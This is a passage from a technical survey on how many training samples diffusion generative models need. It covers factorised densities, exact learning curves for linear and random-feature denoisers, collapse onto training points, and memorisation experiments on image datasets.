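For sequences of tokens, the number of possible sequences, S, takes the place of d. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a length of 1,024 give about 10^4814 sequences, and without further structure n must grow in proportion to S, as *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion* notes. Yoon and Chakraborty (2026), in *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions*, replace S with the effective support size m, roughly the number of distinct sequences in a sample of size n. The TV error is then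 of order √(m/n), which is optimal, but resampling the training set also attains this rate. The KL divergence is stricter, since it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any sequence that the data distribution can produce. When the data distribution gives positive probability to at most m sequences, Blunda, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Under Sparsity*, attain the optimal KL rate, (m/n) log(eS/m). Their sampler does not need to know m. For masked diffusion, its output is exactly a mixture of the training set and uniformly random sequences. If all training sequences are different, half of the outputs are copies and half are random.

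## Densities built from factors of few variables

Data lie near a low-dimensional set when some variables nearly determine others, as neighbouring pixels do. Distant pixels are closer to independent, and the joint values of two independent coordinates fill a whole rectangle rather than a lower-dimensional set. Independence still makes a density easier to learn, because the density then factors into terms that each involve few variables.

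The simplest example with dependence is a chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it:

p(x) = p(x_1) p(x_2 | x_1) p(x_3 | x_2) ⋯ p(x_d | x_(d−1)).

Suppose there are 100 variables with ten possible values each. A table of all joint probabilities has 10^100 entries, but the chain needs only 99 tables of 100 entries, plus ten numbers for x_1. Each sample helps fill in all of these small tables.

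For pixels on a grid, the counterpart is a Markov random field. A graph joins some pairs of pixels, and each pixel is independent of all the others given its neighbours in the graph. A clique is a group of pixels that are all neighbours. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a positive density has this property exactly when it is a product of factors that each depend only on the pixels in one clique. If each pixel's neighbours are the four nearest pixels, the factors involve two variables. If the graph joins all pixels up to two steps apart, counting a diagonal move as one step, the factors are functions of 3×3 patches and involve nine variables. Below, d* is the number of variables in the largest factor.

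### The rate with d* in place of d

Fan, Gu and Li (2025), in *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models*, assume that every factor has smoothness s and that the density lies between 1/C and C on the cube [−1, 1]^d. They prove that a diffusion model reaches a TV error of order

n^(−s/(2s+d*)),

up to logarithms. This is the rate for smooth densities with d* in place of d. No method can do better, because some densities in the class have structure in only d* coordinates and are uniform in the rest. Learning one of these is an ordinary d*-dimensional problem.

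The network is fully connected, and neither its layout nor its training uses the factors, so the theorem holds even if nobody knows which variables interact. The network's size does depend on s/d*, so in practice one has to try several sizes. Like the theorem of Oko and colleagues, this one assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of the loss.

*CINDES* (2025) argues that a density estimator based on classification attains the same rate as diffusion models. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) had already proved that a product of small networks attains the slower rate n^(−1/(4+d*)) when s = 1 and the graph is known. It also proved the optimal rate n^(−1/(2+d*)) in this setting, but for an estimator that is too slow to compute. Fan and colleagues point out that drawing samples from such explicit density estimates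 takes a lot of computation, whereas a diffusion model generates them directly.

Training separate networks for different noise ranges gives an upper bound of n^(−(s+d*/d)/(2s+d*)) in W1. The known lower bound is n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d*)). The two agree when d* = d, but when d* is much smaller than d, the upper bound is hardly better than the TV rate. It is not known which bound is sharp.

### How noise couples the variables

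A diffusion model must learn the scores of the noised data, and noise destroys the factorisation. Let Y, e and e′ be independent standard Gaussians, and let X = Y + e and Z = Y + e′. Then X and Z are independent given Y. If we add independent Gaussian noise of variance τ to all three variables, the noisy Y only partly determines Y, so the noisy X and Z have correlation τ/(τ² + 3τ + 1) given the noisy Y. This is zero without noise and 0.08 at τ = 0.1, peaks at 0.2 when τ = 1, then falls towards zero. In a long chain, noise couples all pairs of variables in this way.

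The density is easy to approximate at very low noise, where it still nearly factorises, and at very high noise, where it is so smooth that a small network is enough. For d = 3,072, d* = 9, s = 2 and n = 3.2 million, Fan and colleagues' conditions for these ranges, ignoring logarithmic factors, are σ_t below 0.32 and σ_t above 0.998. The difficult range between them runs from t ≈ 0.05 to t ≈ 2.8, which is most of the reverse process.

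To handle it, they write each factor at a noised point as its value at x plus the change that the noise causes, then multiply out the product to get a sum over all subsets of the factors. In each term, the factors outside the subset keep their values at x, so each is a function of few variables that a small network can approximate. The rest of the term is the average, over the noise, of the product of the changes in the factors inside the subset.

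Suppose each factor has two variables, s = 1, and the network is 1,000 units wide. Each change is at most of order σ_t, so a subset of three factors contributes a term of at most about σ_t³. If σ_t is below 0.1, this term is less than 0.001, and the approximation can omit it. The term depends on at most six variables, and if σ_t is above 0.1, it hardly varies over distances below 0.1. About 10^6 cells then describe it, and one layer of the network has about 10^6 weights. Larger subsets involve more variables, but their contributions shrink faster, so the same balance holds for every subset size. For s > 1, the proof also separates out the linear part of each change.

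Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models*, had proved the same TV rate with a specially designed network. Their network approximates the noised density, which is an integral over d variables, by summing over a grid of points and reusing the same weights at each point. In the example above it has only about 32,000 distinct weights, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the theorem allows layers of up to about 10^13,800 units. Fan and colleagues call this architecture impractical.

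Kwon and colleagues also trained small diffusion models on five-dimensional data with d* = 1, 2 and 5. At d* = 2 and d* = 5, a diffusion model trained on 500 samples had a lower W1 error than a kernel density estimate from 100,000. The advantage at d* = 5 cannot come from the factors, because a single factor then contains all five variables. They suspect other hidden structure. The test densities also jump or diverge at the edges of the cube, which puts a kernel estimate at a disadvantage. Fully connected networks did as well as networks with shared weights.

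### Independent groups behind a rotation

If the data consist of K independent groups of variables, the groups stay independent after noise is added, so the score splits into K low-dimensional scores. *Single Hidden Layer Diffusion Models Provably Learn Simple Low-Dimensional Structure* (Boffi, Jacot and colleagues, 2025) extends this to groups that an unknown rotation has mixed, so that every coordinate may depend on every group. The score still splits because rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution.

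Their networks come from the Barron class, which Cole and Lu also use. Each hidden unit responds to x along a single direction, which training can choose freely. A function of a few directions therefore needs little total weight. At a fixed noise level, the squared score error is at most of order

Σ_i (K/n)^(2/(d_i+5)),

where d_i is the size of group i, apart from factors polynomial in d. The same type of network adapts to data on a hidden k-dimensional subspace, with an error of order (poly(d)/n)^(2/(k+5)). It does not need the bottleneck of width k that Chen, Huang and colleagues built into theirs.

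An unknown rotation is a mild form of mixing. If the mixing also stretches the data, adding noise makes the groups dependent again. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in all directions would solve this, but Boffi and colleagues leave open how errors in the estimated rescaling affect the result. Their theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimiser of the loss, which is NP-hard in the worst case. In their experiments, the networks worked with a hidden plane in up to 64 dimensions, although quality declined as the dimension grew. A model with fixed random hidden units became unstable at 32 dimensions.

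### Nine variables out of 3,072

With d = 3,072, d* = 9 and s = 2, the TV rate of Fan and colleagues is n^(−2/13). With constants set to 1, reaching a TV error of 0.1 takes 10^6.5, or about 3.2 million, samples, compared with 10^1538 for a general density of the same smoothness. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would give a TV error of 0.19. For a W1 error of 0.1, the upper bound gives about 3 million samples and the lower bound gives about 22,000.

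These figures leave out constants that depend on d. In the theorem of Fan and colleagues, both the factor in front of the rate and the power of log n may depend on d, d*, s, C and the bound on the factors' derivatives. C must be at least 2^d, as in the theorem of Oko and colleagues. The proof by Fan and colleagues sums over all subsets of factors, and the 900 overlapping 3×3 patches of a 32×32 greyscale image have 2^900 ≈ 10^271 subsets.

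Kwon and colleagues explicitly give the exponent of log n in their bound as 2d + 2s + 1, which is 6,149 here. At 3.2 million samples, the log factor alone is about 10^7,200. With the other constants set to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only at n ≈ 10^229,000. Both papers treat d as fixed, and Kwon and colleagues list the case where d grows with n as an open problem.

Some dependence on d is unavoidable. With 341 independent groups of nine variables each, the squared errors roughly add up, so for an overall TV of 0.1, each group's error can be only about 0.1/√341 ≈ 0.005. At the nine-dimensional rate, this takes about 5 × 10^14 samples, instead of the 3.2 million needed for an error of 0.1. By this estimate, the sample size grows like d^(1+d*/(2s)), or d^3.25 in this example, which is polynomial in d for a fixed factor size.

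Boffi and colleagues prove a polynomial dependence for independent groups, but with higher powers. For data of unit variance, their sample size for a KL divergence of ε² from the data noised to level δ contains the factor

d³ K^((d*+7)/2) ε^(−(d*+5)) / δ.

For the same 341 groups, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 5 × 10^46. Neither theorem above establishes a polynomial dependence for overlapping factors.

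### Networks that imitate an inference algorithm

The number of samples needed can be polynomial in d for overlapping factors if their form is known. *Deep Networks as Denoising Algorithms* (Mei and Wu, 2023) studies graphical models such as the Ising model, in which each variable is −1 or +1 and the probability of x is proportional to exp(Σ A_ij x_i x_j). Each factor has two variables, but every variable may interact with every other, and the unknowns are the entries of the matrix A.

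The score at noise level t depends on the average of X_0 given the noised vector x. For a single variable, this average is the tanh term in the earlier two-point example. With interactions, the average m_i of each variable depends on the averages of the others, and a simple approximation repeats the update

m_i ← tanh(e^(−t) x_i/σ_t² + 2 Σ_j A_ij m_j)

until the values settle. Message-passing algorithms refine this scheme with correction terms. Each round multiplies by a matrix and then applies a fixed function to every coordinate, which is also what a layer of a neural network does. Chen and colleagues report that a residual network with L layers and about d²L parameters is enough to approximate the scores. For d = 3,072 and L = 10, that is about 94 million parameters, so the general bounds that count network parameters give a sample size polynomial in d.

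The result requires weak interactions, known as the high-temperature regime. Small factors alone do not make the scores easy to compute. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe work on spin glasses (models with disordered interactions), where abrupt phase transitions along the denoising path obstruct diffusion samplers. This does not conflict with the theorem of Fan and colleagues, which does not account for computing time and allows constants that depend on d.

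Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, applies the same idea to tree-structured models. U-Nets are common image networks that compress a picture in stages and then expand it. Mei interprets them as performing belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm that is exact on trees.

### Do photographs factorise?

The most direct evidence comes from Vandermeulen and colleagues, who compared pairs of pixels in 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Neighbouring pixels were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened with distance. When they looked only at pictures in which a pixel next to the first one had a value near its median, the correlations fell sharply, and two pixels about four columns apart appeared almost independent. They conclude that 3×3 patches are a conservative model, with an effective dimension of 9 instead of 1,024.

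This is weak support for an exact factorisation, because the test used few pictures, one value of the conditioning pixel and only pairs of pixels. Many weak dependences that are invisible in a scatterplot can add up to a large TV error over a whole picture. Vandermeulen and colleagues say that the grid with only nearest neighbours falls far short as a model of real images. They argue that filling in a missing region of one photograph requires a border 12 pixels wide, and they suggest a graph that joins pixels up to six steps apart. With diagonals included, its cliques are 7×7 patches.

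Colour triples the number of variables per patch. The sample sizes below are for a TV of 0.1 at s = 2, with all constants set to 1:

| Largest factor | Variables d* | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring grey pixels | 2 | 1,000 |
| 3×3 grey patch | 9 | 3.2 million |
| 2×2 colour patch | 12 | 10^8 |
| 3×3 colour patch | 27 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 7×7 grey patch | 49 | 3 × 10^26 |

The required number of samples is far below 10^1538 in every row, but only the smallest patches bring it within reach of real training sets. The exponent grows with the area of the patch, so the conclusion depends heavily on how far direct dependence extends.

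The smoothness conditions also fit photographs badly. If a factor makes two neighbouring pixels differ by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, it is e^800 (about 10^347) times larger when the pixels are equal than when they are at opposite extremes. The constants in the theorems must cover such ratios. Vandermeulen and colleagues therefore see factorisation as complementing the manifold hypothesis, which describes nearby pixels well, while conditional independence describes distant ones.

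Global properties such as the type of scene are a further difficulty. If a picture may show either a forest or a beach, distant patches remain dependent given the pixels between them, unless those pixels show which it is. They usually do in a large photograph, but may not in a noisy or nearly blank one. Tree models with hidden variables, like those Mei studies, can represent such shared causes.

### Sparse priors

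The rates for factorised densities all apply to classes that allow arbitrary smooth variation within each group of d* variables. The sparse priors of Goyal and Póczos give such variation little weight, and their TV rate of √(k/n) has the same exponent in every dimension. The sparse dimension k behaves much like a number of unknown parameters. A 32×32 greyscale image has 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels, so a grid model with one unknown interaction strength per pair might have a k of about 2,000. Reaching a TV error of 0.1 would then take about 200,000 samples, with constants set to 1.

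A prior is sparse, for example, if the distributions it allows form a set of low Assouad dimension. That is, the number of small balls needed to cover a larger ball in the set grows only as a low power of the ratio of their radii. The matching upper bound also requires a limit on the likelihood ratio between any two distributions in the set, though this limit may grow slowly with n. The sparse dimension can still grow with d, and the theorems do not determine how large it is for photographs.

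Goyal and Póczos cite a 2026 scaling study by Liang and colleagues as evidence that real distributions are easier to learn than the worst case. From its results, they derive a Fréchet Inception distance that falls roughly as n^(−0.54), close to the exponent 1/2 in their theory. The match is less close than it looks, because this distance is by definition a squared quantity. Its square root falls as n^(−0.27), which at s = 2 is about the TV exponent for factors of three or four variables. Computing power also grew with n in that study. The distance also compares only the means and covariances of image features, which are much easier to learn than a full distribution.

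## Exact learning curves in the high-dimensional limit

The bounds in the previous sections cover whole classes of distributions, and their constants are either unknown or enormous. Methods from statistical physics and random matrix theory are less general, but they give the exact error for one simple data distribution and one simple network in the limit of large d, usually with the ratio n/d held constant. This is possible because averages over very many coordinates hardly vary from one training set to the next. The result is a learning curve, a formula for the typical error as a function of n/d with no unspecified constants.

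### The linear denoiser

Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the network can only multiply its input by a matrix, with a separate matrix for each noise level. Minimising the training loss gives the score estimate

−(e^(−2t) Σ̂ + σ_t² I)^(−1) x,

where Σ̂ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the n training examples. This is the exact score of noised Gaussian data with covariance Σ̂, so the sampler draws from that Gaussian. Learning the distribution therefore amounts to estimating a covariance matrix.

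When Σ = I, each off-diagonal entry of Σ̂ is an average of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its mean squared error is 1/n. Each row has d entries, so the squared error is about d/n per row and d²/n in total. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the learned variances range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, compute the resulting KL divergence between the generated and true distributions. For n well above d, it is about d/(4n) per coordinate. This holds for any Σ, because applying the same invertible linear map to both distributions leaves the KL divergence unchanged. For d = 3,072, the exact limiting formulas give:

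| n/d | n | Learned variances (true value 1) | KL per coordinate | Total KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,144 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.15 | 471 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 30,720 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 0.026 | 79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 307,200 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 0.0025 | 7.7 | 0.95 |
| 24,576 | 75 million | 0.987 to 1.013 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The TV column relies on the log-likelihood ratio being nearly Gaussian, since it is a sum over thousands of directions. An accurate result per coordinate takes a number of samples proportional to d, but a TV of 0.1 takes about 8d². The d² scaling matches the number of unknowns, since a covariance matrix of this size has 4.7 million distinct entries. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would be too few for a small TV even if images were exactly Gaussian. In this field, the claim that n must grow linearly with the dimension usually refers to the error per coordinate.

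Girsanov's theorem gives the same value. The squared score error at noise level t is about e^(−4t) d²/n, which integrates to d²/(4n) over all noise levels. Girsanov's bound is exact here because the learned score is itself the score of a noised distribution, so all of the score error becomes error in the output distribution.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

If n is below d, at least d − n of the learned variances are exactly zero. In those directions the learned score is −x/σ_t² instead of −x, about 50 times too large at t = 0.01, and the KL divergence is infinite. Stopping at a positive noise level or penalising large weights gives the learned variances a positive minimum. Merger and Goldt find that the best minimum is lower when n is larger or when the variances in Σ differ more.

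Unequal variances help, because a model loses little by missing a direction in which the data hardly vary. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, describe this precisely. Averaged over training sets, a linear denoiser fitted to n samples at noise variance τ behaves like the ideal denoiser at a higher noise variance κ, which solves

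κ = τ + (κ/n) Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ).

Here λ_j is the true variance along direction j, and the noise is added without shrinking the data. The ideal denoiser multiplies the component along direction j by λ_j/(λ_j + τ), and the fitted one multiplies it by λ_j/(λ_j + κ) on average.

For example, suppose 100 of 3,000 directions have variance 1, the other 2,900 have variance 0.001, and n = 300. As τ goes to zero, κ tends to 0.0134, and the fitted denoiser keeps 99% of the signal in the strong directions but only 7% in the weak ones. The ideal denoiser would keep all of it in both. So 300 samples are enough for the strong directions, although d is ten times larger. If all 3,000 variances were 1, κ would be 9 and the fitted denoiser would keep 10% of the signal in each direction.

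The denoiser also varies between training sets. At each noise level, it varies most in directions whose true variance equals κ, and for large n this variation falls as 1/n. Fine image details lie in low-variance directions, so they need the most data.

### Models that agree but miss a direction

One practical test of a generative model is to train two copies on separate data and check whether they turn the same noise into the same image. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) calculates the result of this test for linear models. For near-isotropic data, the average cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.72 at n = d and about 0.975 at n = 10d.

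In the next example, the data have variance 1 + β along one hidden direction u and variance 1 in all others. The leading direction of Σ̂ carries information about u only if n/d exceeds 1/β², which is 25 for β = 0.2. At n = 10d, the two models agree almost perfectly, but their learned leading directions are unrelated to each other and to u. Missing u also has little effect on KL divergence, adding less than 0.01 to a total of about 79 at d = 3,072, but it shows up in a distance that compares the distributions along the direction where they differ most.

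In photographs, variance falls off so steeply across directions that two models agree on the leading direction from very few samples. Maillard and Goldt therefore compare correlations between Fourier coefficients, which removes the effect of unequal variances. Measured this way, the leading pattern in images generated by diffusion models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, appears abruptly as n grows, as the theory predicts.

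Linear models hardly ever copy their training data. A model trained on a single example can only output multiples of it. With n examples, however, the largest cosine similarity between an output and a training point in high dimension is about √(2 log n / n), or 0.30 at n = 100 and 0.12 at n = 1,000. Trained networks can copy examples from far larger training sets, which a theory of linear models cannot explain.

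### Two Gaussian clusters

Cui, Krzakala and colleagues solved a case with a nonlinear network in *Analysis of Learning a Flow-based Generative Model from Limited Sample Complexity* (2023). The data form two equally likely Gaussian clusters with centres μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. At each noise level the network computes c x + w φ(w · x), where φ is a function such as tanh, and training adjusts the number c and the vector w. The exact denoiser for this distribution has almost the same form.

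In this analysis, d grows while n stays fixed, and ‖μ‖² = d, so the coordinates of μ have a typical size of 1. The squared error in the centre of each generated cluster, averaged over coordinates, then falls like 1/n. No method improves on this rate, because even an ideal estimator that knows σ and the form of the distribution has an error of σ²/(n + σ²) per coordinate.

A fixed n is enough for this kind of accuracy because each sample gives one noisy measurement of each of the d unknown coordinates, and the clusters are so far apart that it is clear which one each sample belongs to. Learning the whole distribution takes more samples. With σ = 1 and n = 99, the ideal squared error is 0.01 per coordinate. At d = 3,072 the centre is then off by about 5.5 standard deviations, which gives a TV of 0.99. Reaching a TV of 0.1 takes about 49,000 samples, or 16d, if the centres are the only source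 of error. Cui, Krzakala and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of clusters a fixed distance apart, where the network needs on the order of d samples to learn the centres.

The learned vector w also contains a trace of the particular noise vectors used in training, and this trace shrinks like 1/n. The paper attributes the absence of copying to the network being too small to overfit badly and already having nearly the right form. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations in up to 50,000 dimensions match it closely.

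### Training as a search for subspaces

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, study data on several mutually orthogonal subspaces, with a unit-variance Gaussian on each. Their network combines one linear denoiser per subspace, using weights that depend on the input.

With a single subspace of dimension k, the denoiser is c V Vᵀx, where V is a d × k matrix with orthonormal columns. The loss on a training example x_i is

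‖x_i‖² − (2c − c²) ‖Vᵀx_i‖²

plus a term that does not depend on V. Since c lies between 0 and 1, training looks for the k directions that capture the most variance, which is ordinary principal component analysis. With several subspaces, training also has to sort the examples into groups that each fit one subspace, a standard problem called subspace clustering.

Learning succeeds once the number of samples from each subspace exceeds its dimension k, since it generally takes k points to span a k-dimensional subspace. Ten subspaces of dimension 30 need about 300 samples, whatever the ambient dimension d. By contrast, the worst-case rates for data on subspaces are exponential in k, because they cover any distribution within each subspace.

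This number is so small because the model fixes the distribution within each subspace in advance. If the covariance within a subspace were unknown, the calculation for the linear denoiser would apply with k in place of d. Reaching a TV of 0.1 within one subspace of dimension 30 would then take about 8k² = 7,200 samples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their mixture model with a U-Net by starting both from the same noise and measuring the distance between the resulting pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance was 57.6 for the mixture and 72.6 for a single Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 31.3 and 33.6, so the subspaces explained little more than a single Gaussian did.

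### Networks with random features

A random-feature network has p hidden units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The loss is quadratic in the trained weights, so its minimiser has a closed form. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) calculates the minimiser's error for Gaussian data when d, n and p grow in fixed proportions.

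The network generalises when p, its number of trained weights per output coordinate, is below the number of training points n, and starts to memorise when p exceeds n. Roughly, this is because the empirical score close to a training point x_i at low noise is −x/σ_t² plus a constant vector that depends on i. The first term is the same for every training point, so memorising the training set requires fitting n different constants for each output coordinate with p weights. Using more noised copies of each training point improves generalisation when p is below n and strengthens memorisation when p is above n.

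George and Macris extend the calculation to data on a low-dimensional set in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*. For a k-dimensional subspace, with p = 1,000d, the number of samples n needed to bring the rescaled score error per coordinate below a fixed threshold grows roughly in proportion to k. Even a slight bend in the subspace, with 5% of the variance coming from a nonlinear term, reduces the advantage of a small k and moves the curves for different k closer together.

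In this limit, the nonlinear term has the same effect on the network as independent noise of variance 0.05 in all d coordinates. At t = 0.001, that is 25 times the variance of the noise the forward process has added. The network therefore behaves as if the data filled the whole space. The estimators in the worst-case theorems for curved surfaces avoid this problem by adapting to the surface piece by piece, which fixed random features cannot do. The calculation relies on an approximation that George and Macris prove only for a restricted class of functions.

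### When the empirical score collapses onto training points

The empirical score is the opposite extreme from a linear denoiser. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) determine the noise level at which the empirical score begins to pull each path towards a single training point, and they call this effect collapse.

Their argument compares volumes. At noise level t, the noised copies of one training point fill a region of volume about (2πe σ_t²)^(d/2), so the n training points together fill at most n times as much. If the data are Gaussian with variance v in each coordinate, the true noised distribution fills a region of volume (2πe (e^(−2t) v + σ_t²))^(d/2). At high noise the n regions overlap and cover the true one, so the empirical score is accurate. At low noise they are separate islands. The change happens when the two volumes are equal:

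n = (1 + v/(e^(2t) − 1))^(d/2), or t_C = ½ log(1 + v/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

With v = 1, the formula gives:

| Dimension | Collapse level t_C for n = 50,000 | n needed for t_C = 0.35 | n needed for t_C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 31 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 30,000 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 3,072 | 2.5 | 10^458 | 10^2616 |

With 50,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions, a sampler that uses the exact empirical score starts collapsing onto one training point almost immediately, at t = 2.5, when the noised data retain only 8% of the original signal. Delaying collapse to any fixed noise level requires a number of samples exponential in d.

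The exponential growth comes from the estimator, since a linear denoiser trained on the same Gaussian data reaches a fixed error per coordinate with n proportional to d. The linear denoiser can fit only a covariance matrix, so it cannot form a separate density peak around each training point. Larger networks can, but *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) shows that they begin to do so only after a training time proportional to n.

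The volume condition also applies to non-Gaussian data. Collapse begins when log n equals the mutual information between the clean and the noised data, which measures how much a noised point reveals about its origin. If the data lie on a k-dimensional subspace, only the directions within it count, so the exponent contains k instead of d. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) calculates the collapse level for such data, and *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same criterion for discrete data.

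*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) extends the condition to models that observe only some measurements of the noised data. If coordinates are independent with variance 1, a denoiser that takes only 27 of them as input, as many as in a 3×3 colour patch, avoids collapse down to t = 0.35 with about 11,000 samples instead of 10^458.

Biroli and colleagues tested the criterion on large U-Nets trained on 200 to 2,000 images, few enough for the networks to approximate the empirical score. They copied a path partway through generation and let the two copies continue with independent noise. The two copies started to reach the same training image when the path was copied at about the predicted noise level.

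### Trained networks compared with the solved models

Several predictions of the linear theory hold approximately for trained networks. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained image networks on photographs of faces. With n = 3,000 training images, the generated faces were too smooth, too close to the average face, and varied too little in low-variance directions, as the theory predicts for small n. With n = 30,000, they compared the pictures that two separately trained U-Nets produced from the same starting noise. The predicted and observed differences had a rank correlation of 0.33 across starting noises, but the observed differences were much larger.

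Merger and Goldt found that the test loss of both linear models and U-Nets levels off at n of order d. Both keep improving beyond that point, but the constant term in the loss hides this. As n grew, U-Nets approached the best linear denoiser in most directions and at most noise levels. They moved away from it in the strongest directions at low noise, probably because the data are least Gaussian there.

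A linear denoiser cannot learn structure beyond the mean and covariance, however much data it has. For data that equal −1 or +1 with equal probability, its generated distribution converges to a standard Gaussian, whose total variation distance from the data distribution is 1. Learning structure beyond the covariance can also take more samples. Maillard and Goldt point to related problems, such as finding hidden non-Gaussian directions, in which the number of samples n must be at least of order d². At d = 3,072, d² is about 9 million.

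Exact results for networks that learn their own features are rarer. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, analyse a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once, on data with a hidden low-dimensional structure. They calculate how low-dimensional projections of the generated distribution depend on the number of samples n. In their model, the generated distribution can miss some of the data's clusters, and training a new model on the old one's output can make this worse.

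## How many training images trained networks need

The solvable models leave out most of what an image network does, so the evidence on sample size for real networks comes from experiments. The usual experiment is to train the same network on image sets of increasing size n and compare its outputs with the training images or with the outputs of a second network.

### Networks trained on separate images

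Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained U-Nets with 7.6 million parameters on CelebA faces reduced to 80×80 pixels. After removing near-duplicate images, they trained pairs of networks, one on n images and the other on n different images, with n increasing tenfold from 1 to 100,000. They then ran both networks in each pair from the same starting noise.

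Up to n = 100, each network returned near-copies of its own training images, so the two outputs were unrelated. At n = 1,000, the outputs were distorted but still resembled particular training images. At n = 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which resembled no image in either training set. At that size, the denoising error on the training images matched the error on new images at every noise level. From some starting points, however, the two networks' outputs diverged about halfway through generation and ended as different faces.

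Bedroom photographs of the same size gave a similar result at n = 100,000. At 32×32, 20,000 bedroom images per set were enough for two much smaller convolutional networks, with 700,000 parameters each, to agree.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also measured how the required n changes with resolution. They trained networks on images from 20×20 to 160×160 pixels and recorded the n at which the gap between training and test error fell to a fixed threshold. Larger images needed more data, but n increased much less from 80×80 to 160×160 than from 40×40 to 80×80. In the worst-case rate for densities of smoothness 2, each of these doublings in resolution multiplies the exponent in the required n by about four. The researchers also enlarged the network with the image, from 360,000 to 31 million parameters, so the results show the joint effect of dimension and capacity. The gap measures only overfitting,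 and a network too small to overfit has no gap at any n.

### Different models, same pictures

Networks of different designs also tend to produce matching images from the same noise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer, with different training losses, samplers and noise schedules. They fed the same 10,000 noise vectors to each pair of models and used a network that detects copied images to count how often the two outputs matched. Even the least similar pair matched on 70% of the inputs. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older types of image generator, showed no such agreement.

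All seven models were trained on the same 50,000 images, however, so their agreement does not show that their outputs are independent of the training set. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied n, models trained on very small sets agreed because they all copied the same training images, and their outputs matched those of the exact empirical score. As n grew, the agreement weakened and then returned, but now the models generated new images. Agreement between models trained on the same images is therefore evidence of learning only if the outputs are also new. Kadkhodaie and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training models on separate sets.

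### How many images a network can copy

In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) looked for the training set size at which models stop copying their training images. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A standard U-Net trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies among 10,000 outputs at any point in training. With 2,000 or 5,000 images, copies became common. With 1,000 images, more than 90% of the outputs were copies after 40,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual number.

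Finding no copies of training images in 10,000 outputs rules out only copying rates above about 0.03%. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted 200 to 300 training images from about a million outputs of standard diffusion models, a rate that would be hard to detect in a sample of 10,000.

Gu and colleagues define the memorisation threshold as the largest n at which at least 90% of outputs are copies. For the same network, this threshold was about 1,000 for 32×32 images, slightly above 4,000 for 16×16 images and about 8,000 for 8×8 images. The exact empirical score shows the opposite trend, since copying is easier to escape in fewer dimensions. But even 8×8 colour images have d = 192, and by the volume argument of Biroli and colleagues the empirical score would need about 10^29 such images to delay its collapse to t = 0.35. The thresholds of Gu and colleagues are far smaller, and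 they indicate how many images the network can reproduce, not how many it needs to estimate a density.

Other changes to the network or its training support this reading:

- Making the network 2.5 times as wide raised the threshold about fourfold, to roughly 5,000.
- A strong penalty on large weights cut the share of copies at n = 2,000 from 61% to 0.03%.
- Attaching a different label to each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and training the network to generate from labels, raised the share of copies from zero to more than 65%.

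In the last case neither n nor the images changed, so a memorisation threshold depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the data.

### How fast the dependence on the training set fades

Beyond the threshold, the outputs still depend on the training set, though less visibly. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence by how much one generated image reveals about which of several independently trained models produced it. They call this mutual information between the image and the model "model information". It is zero if all the models have the same output distribution. As the noise level falls, it grows at a rate proportional to the squared distance between one model's score and the average score of all the models at the same point, so it can be estimated from the networks without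 knowing the true score.

Pai and colleagues trained U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They trained four networks per setting, each on its own random set. On a simpler dataset, estimates from four networks nearly matched those from ten.

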